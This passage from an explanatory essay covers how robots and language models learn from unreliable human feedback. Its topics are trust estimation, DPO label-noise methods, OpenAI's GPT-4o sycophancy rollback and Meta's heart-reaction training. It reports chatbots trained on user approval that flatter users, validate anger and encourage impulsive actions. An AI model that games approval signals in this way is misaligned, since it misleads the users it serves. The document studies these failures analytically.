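where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A positive βₖ gives the usual Boltzmann choice between two options. At zero the person chooses at random, and with a negative βₖ they usually pick the worse movement.

Nobody tells the robot who is reliable, so it learns the reward and the trust values together. After each answer, it changes its trust in that person by

α(y − σ(βₖΔR))ΔR

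where ΔR is its current estimate of R(A) − R(B), and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Suppose ΔR is 1 in every comparison, so the robot always rates A higher. The table gives the average change in trust, before multiplying by α, for three people who agree with the robot more or less often.

| Current trust | Agrees 90% of the time | Agrees 50% | Agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.63 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
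| 0 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 1 | +0.17 | −0.23 | −0.63 |
| Trust settles at | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |

Trust in the random person drifts back to zero whether it is positive or negative. The contrary person ends up with as much influence as the reliable one, but in the opposite direction. Each answer moves the estimated R(A) − R(B) in proportion to βₖ(y − σ(βₖΔR)), so a negative βₖ reverses the answer's effect. Someone who is wrong 90 percent of the time provides as much information as someone who is right 90 percent of the time, so ignoring the contrary person would waste information.

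Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with four simulated teachers, one of whom always leaned towards the worse movement. In a sweeping task, the robot succeeded about 85 percent of the time with their method and almost never when it trusted all the teachers equally. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons without considering who made them succeeded about half as often as theirs. When that teacher answered at random instead, every method learned the task and the differences were smaller.

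In a walking task with five teachers, a contrary teacher was at first more useful than a random one. After 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one contrary one, but 263 when a third random teacher replaced the contrary one. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

These contrary teachers were an unusually easy case because they reversed every answer. When a simulated teacher reversed only a quarter or half of its answers, the robot's trust in that teacher ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the robot mostly ignored the answers.

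### When the majority is wrong

The robot can't tell from the comparisons alone which people are reliable. If it reverses the sign of the reward and of every trust value, the probability of each answer stays the same. So the same answers fit a group of three reliable people and one contrary person just as well as a group of one reliable person and three contrary ones.

The method's starting values determine which of these explanations it settles on. It starts with a reward of zero for every movement and the same positive trust in everyone, so its first update is close to a simple vote. Later updates increase its trust in people who agree with the result. In 200 simulated runs, it always learned the right reward from three reliable people and one contrary person, but never from one reliable person and three contrary people. When it started with large random rewards instead, it learned the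 right reward from the mostly reliable group in only 36 percent of runs.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried every mix of reliable, random and contrary people in a group of ten. The robot learned the right reward about 99 percent of the time when reliable people outnumbered contrary ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. Random people made little difference, so reliable people don't have to be a majority of the whole group.

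How often this condition holds depends on why people are wrong. If each person independently has a 70 percent chance of being reliable and a 30 percent chance of being contrary, reliable people outnumber contrary ones 65 percent of the time in a group of four and 85 percent in a group of ten. A larger group doesn't help if most people share the same bias, because the robot will learn that bias and reverse the answers of anyone who doesn't have it.

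People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose three people want the cup low and a fourth, who can't reach down, needs it high. All four want it upright. If 60 percent of the comparisons are about height and every reward difference is 1, the robot agrees with the fourth person 40 percent of the time, and its trust in her settles at ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Because this value is negative, the robot treats her answers about height as evidence for a low cup and her answers about spills as evidence for tilting it, which does more harm than ignoring her would.

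Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a dissenter's feedback can override a valid preference. They suggest fixing the direction of the reward with outside evidence, such as comparisons whose answers the designer already knows. That would help when most people are wrong, but with a single trust value per person, the fourth person's needs would still count as errors.

### Why an agent preferred the low-reward teacher

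An agent can also choose one teacher to follow. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave a simulated agent five teachers that had learned to reach the same corner of a grid under different rewards. The agent followed whichever teacher had the highest total reward so far.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Penalty per step | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | 0.1 | about 1% |
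| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 | about 5% |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| High penalty | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 | 93% |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that agents value consistency over high rewards. They suggest that small step penalties kept the conservative teacher's total higher during early failures, and that this lead then sustained itself. But 100 wasted steps lose 5 points with the conservative teacher and only 1 with the low-penalty teacher, so the low-penalty teacher's total should have been higher. The selection rule only adds up rewards, so it doesn't measure consistency.

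The agent's choice is also weak evidence of the quality of the advice. The shortest route is best under all five rewards, so a teacher with a reward of 5 can give the same directions as one with a reward of 100. Totals measured on different scales are therefore a poor basis for choosing whom to trust. The summary of results gives no success rate for this experiment, so it doesn't show that trusting the conservative teacher was wise. A designer could instead compare teachers by the average result of their advice, measured under a single reward.

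### What naive trust means for a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It treats an answer as having a high reward if training has made that answer more probable than it was in a frozen copy of the original model. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, write the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers, called the margin, as

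m = b[log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and b sets the scale. Researchers call this constant β, but it isn't the rationality coefficient. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with b = 1 the margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model then predicts the recorded choice with a probability of σ(1.39) = 80 percent.

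DPO minimises −log σ(m), which pushes the margin m up with a strength of 1 − σ(m). This strength is always positive, so DPO never stops pushing towards what the person chose. This is naive trust because it treats every recorded choice as correct.

Unlike the naive update for robots, DPO hardly changes the model when the model already predicts the person's choice, and changes it most when the choice contradicts the model's prediction. Some of these contradicting choices are what the model needs to learn, but they also tend to include mislabelled pairs.

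### Assuming that one label in ten is wrong

Conservative DPO assumes that people's choices are recorded the wrong way round with some probability ε. It uses a technique called label smoothing, which replaces the loss with

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The push on the margin becomes (1 − ε) − σ(m). With ε = 0.1, it reaches zero when σ(m) = 0.9, which means m = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The trust values above settled at the same number for the same reason, since answers from a person who is right 90 percent of the time never justify a prediction of more than 90 percent.

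| Current margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Push with DPO | Push with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Smoothing prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't target suspicious labels. It reduces every push by 0.1, so a pair whose label strongly contradicts the model's prediction still gets a push of 0.85.

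*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the smoothed loss as an approximation. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the exact probability of the recorded choice is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Taking the logarithm of this directly would give a push of only 0.26 at a margin of −3, because at that margin a wrong label is a better explanation than a preference the model has missed. This is closer to the robot's relevance method. But the exact version has no limit at ln 9, and would keep pushing the margin up slightly however large it became.

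Robust DPO makes a different correction. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(m) is the ordinary DPO loss. At ε = 0.1, each pair counts 1.125 times in the recorded direction and −0.125 times in the other. Averaged over correct and wrong labels, this equals the loss with perfect labels. But the push on a single pair with a margin of 0 is 0.625, stronger than with ordinary DPO, so the method is less cautious about each pair than its name suggests. At ε = 0.4 the two factors grow to 3 and −2, which greatly magnifies chance variation in small datasets, and at ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information at all.

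### What caution loses when the labels are good

Cho and colleagues trained three language models on a standard preference dataset without adding errors, then had another model compare their answers with those of models trained with ordinary DPO. A win rate of 50 percent means the two are equally good. Conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, fell below that in 18 of 21 comparisons and averaged 46 percent. Label smoothing did more harm than good here, even though the dataset must have contained some natural errors.

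Caution doesn't always have this drawback. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a language model to match the preferences of separate reward models, and its pessimistic version allows for uncertainty about which reward model is right. This worked about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that many earlier robust methods are too conservative because they guard against every kind of change in the data. Their method considers only uncertainty about people's preferences and penalises confidence only where the evidence for a preference is weak.

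Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, mixes three treatments for each pair: reinforcing the recorded choice, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie. It weights each treatment by the evidence for it, which comes from comparing the pair's margin with the running average during training. A margin far above average counts as evidence that the label is right, one far below as evidence that it is reversed, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. Early in training, before the margins are informative, the method uses ordinary DPO.

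It won 60.5 percent of the time against DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, while the next-best method won 55.5 percent. It also stayed ahead when the researchers reversed some labels on purpose. With 30 percent reversed, it still beat a DPO model trained on the original labels 62 percent of the time on one set of questions, while most other methods won less than 40 percent. That set has only 80 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

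Reversing labels was important to this result. In a smaller comparison, the full method averaged 59 percent, compared with 52 percent when it could not reverse labels and 53 percent when it only gave less weight to doubtful pairs.

However, PLC-DPO evaluates people's labels using the same model that those labels are supposed to correct. When the researchers had reversed only 5 percent of the labels, the method still put about 27 percent of its total weight on reversal. Natural errors could account for some of this, but a pair can also look suspicious just because the model agrees with its label less than usual. Cho and colleagues stress that the weights aren't probabilities of error. They also checked for self-confirmation with a separate reward model, which often disagreed with the same labels that their method tended to reverse. This is somewhat reassuring, although two models can share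 a mistake.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Paid raters usually compare answers under written guidelines, while chatbot users rate an answer by pressing a button if they feel like it. OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

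According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including user memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this explanation an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause.

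Adding user ratings to a reward can reverse a model's behaviour even when their weight is modest. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the predicted user rating is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the ratings make up more than 25 percent of the total reward, even if neither signal changes.

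OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, and the company gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts. The live test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval.

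OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Researchers at Meta measured these side effects more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. About one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers treated every other message as a negative example, although most users who liked an answer probably didn't react.

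Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The team then trained new versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts.

| Weight on helpfulness, safety and hearts | Change in hearts in live use | Helpfulness and safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | baseline | baseline |
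| 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | both lower, helpfulness only slightly |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | both lower, helpfulness more so |

If the baseline was one heart per thousand messages, the largest gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Training for that gain changed the chatbot's behavior as a whole. Its tone became more cheerful, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had been a good predictor for chatbots that weren't trained on its scores, but it still wasn't a safe target for training.

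The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but had little success and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Han and colleagues also note that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. A system that keeps a separate trust value for each person can handle a few people who mislead it on purpose, if they behave consistently and don't outnumber everyone else.

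### Learning from what users say next

A user's follow-up message contains more information than a heart reaction. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses this to train the model to respond as it would have if it had already seen the reply, without ratings or a reward model.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on what users said, as well as on whether they were satisfied, helped on short questions written by people but not on longer and more complex ones.

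One difficulty is that a single message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user may point out a factual error, ask for an example from cooking and then request a poem. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts and learn from them separately:

- A correction that any good answer to the request would need becomes part of the model's default behaviour.
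- A preference that only some good answers would satisfy trains a second component, which reads the finished answer and decides whether to suggest a change.
- An unrelated, unclear or conflicting remark teaches the model nothing.

In one set of real conversations, the model assigned 19 percent of the parts to default behaviour, 43 percent to conditional preferences and the remaining 38 percent to neither. A naive learner would have turned every part into a general lesson.

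On a benchmark with simulated users, this raised the average score of one model from 49.2 to 55.9 and of another from 49.8 to 53.2. With a method that learned from each whole message, the models scored 49.6 and 48.7, which barely helped the first and slightly harmed the second. After training on real conversations, the second model gained 3.8 points on a test of following instructions, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

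The second component also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Without training examples of answers that needed no change, the score for following instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6, about 8 points below the model that had not learned from users.

Simulated users make the problem look easier than it is. They gave fully usable feedback on 97 percent of tasks, while real users did so on 50 percent.

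### Polite thanks for a failed task

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that did tasks during the day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In the main experiments, the model shopped for simulated users. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two.

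Kongsilp then trained separate judges to read the users' reactions. One judge treated polite thanks as a sign of success. For example, after a failed search for shoes, a user thanked the model for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the highest score. Three of the five models that used this judge trained on one to three such failures on their first night, and their scores dropped to between 0 and 3 by the next day. They never recovered, because once they stopped completing purchases, they had only failures to learn from.

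A stricter judge first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result at all.

| | Earlier judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Polite complaints and give-ups read as success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Plain acceptances read as success | 70% | 59% |
| Models still working well after 14 days | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The judge removed almost all of the false approvals and only a sixth of the real ones, but the four successful models then declined, from scores of 53 to 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 on day 60. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, nearly all of them real successes, while the models with the true-outcome judge had learned from about twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline. An experiment in which the models with the true-outcome judge also learned from only two attempts a day would help to settle this.

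A user's reaction can't reveal what the user doesn't know, even if it is interpreted correctly. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had really changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the accepted attempts were failures. The larger of two models went from completing 23 percent of tasks to 4 percent. With the true outcome as feedback, it still dropped to 13 percent, so bad feedback doesn't explain the whole decline.

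These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shopping task they mostly just learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may be less fragile. Still, designers can take a practical rule from the customer-service result, to learn from approval only when the user could check the outcome. Like Gaikwad's flag for informative situations, this rule selects inputs by whether people can judge.

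### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Much of what applies to the cup robot also applies to a language model. The robot could represent the table but not the woman's body. If a reward model can measure how friendly an answer sounds, but not how it affects the user over the following months, it will use friendliness to account for the user's approval.

But the woman sees the cup sink when she teaches the robot something by accident, and she can push again. A chatbot user presses a button once, and the effect appears weeks later in a model that everyone uses. The people who react may also differ from the people whose answers change. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, but a model trained on them may take the same tone with someone who wants help with a tax form.

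The amount of data also changes the risk. A robot arm gets a handful of corrections, so chance errors are a serious concern. If 55 percent of a language model's users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, a sample of 100 ratings could easily miss that preference, but a million ratings would establish it almost beyond doubt. The developer would know very precisely what users like but would have learned nothing more about what is good for them.

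None of the methods for judging reliability would flag such ratings. The users are sincere and consistent, so β would be high when fitted to their ratings under a reward that favors flattery. Estimating trust for each person would give the majority more weight and might reverse the answers of people who dislike flattery. Checking whether the user gave a clear verdict wouldn't help either, because these verdicts are clear. The developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether the advice worked, or a separate standard for honesty that approval can't outweigh.

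Like the robot, a language model can follow a correction without learning from it permanently. If a user asks for shorter answers, the model can give them for the rest of the conversation while its weights stay the same. The developer can then set a much stricter test for changing the weights, which affects every user. This protects other users from one person's unusual or mistaken feedback, but it doesn't protect users from flattery they ask for themselves.
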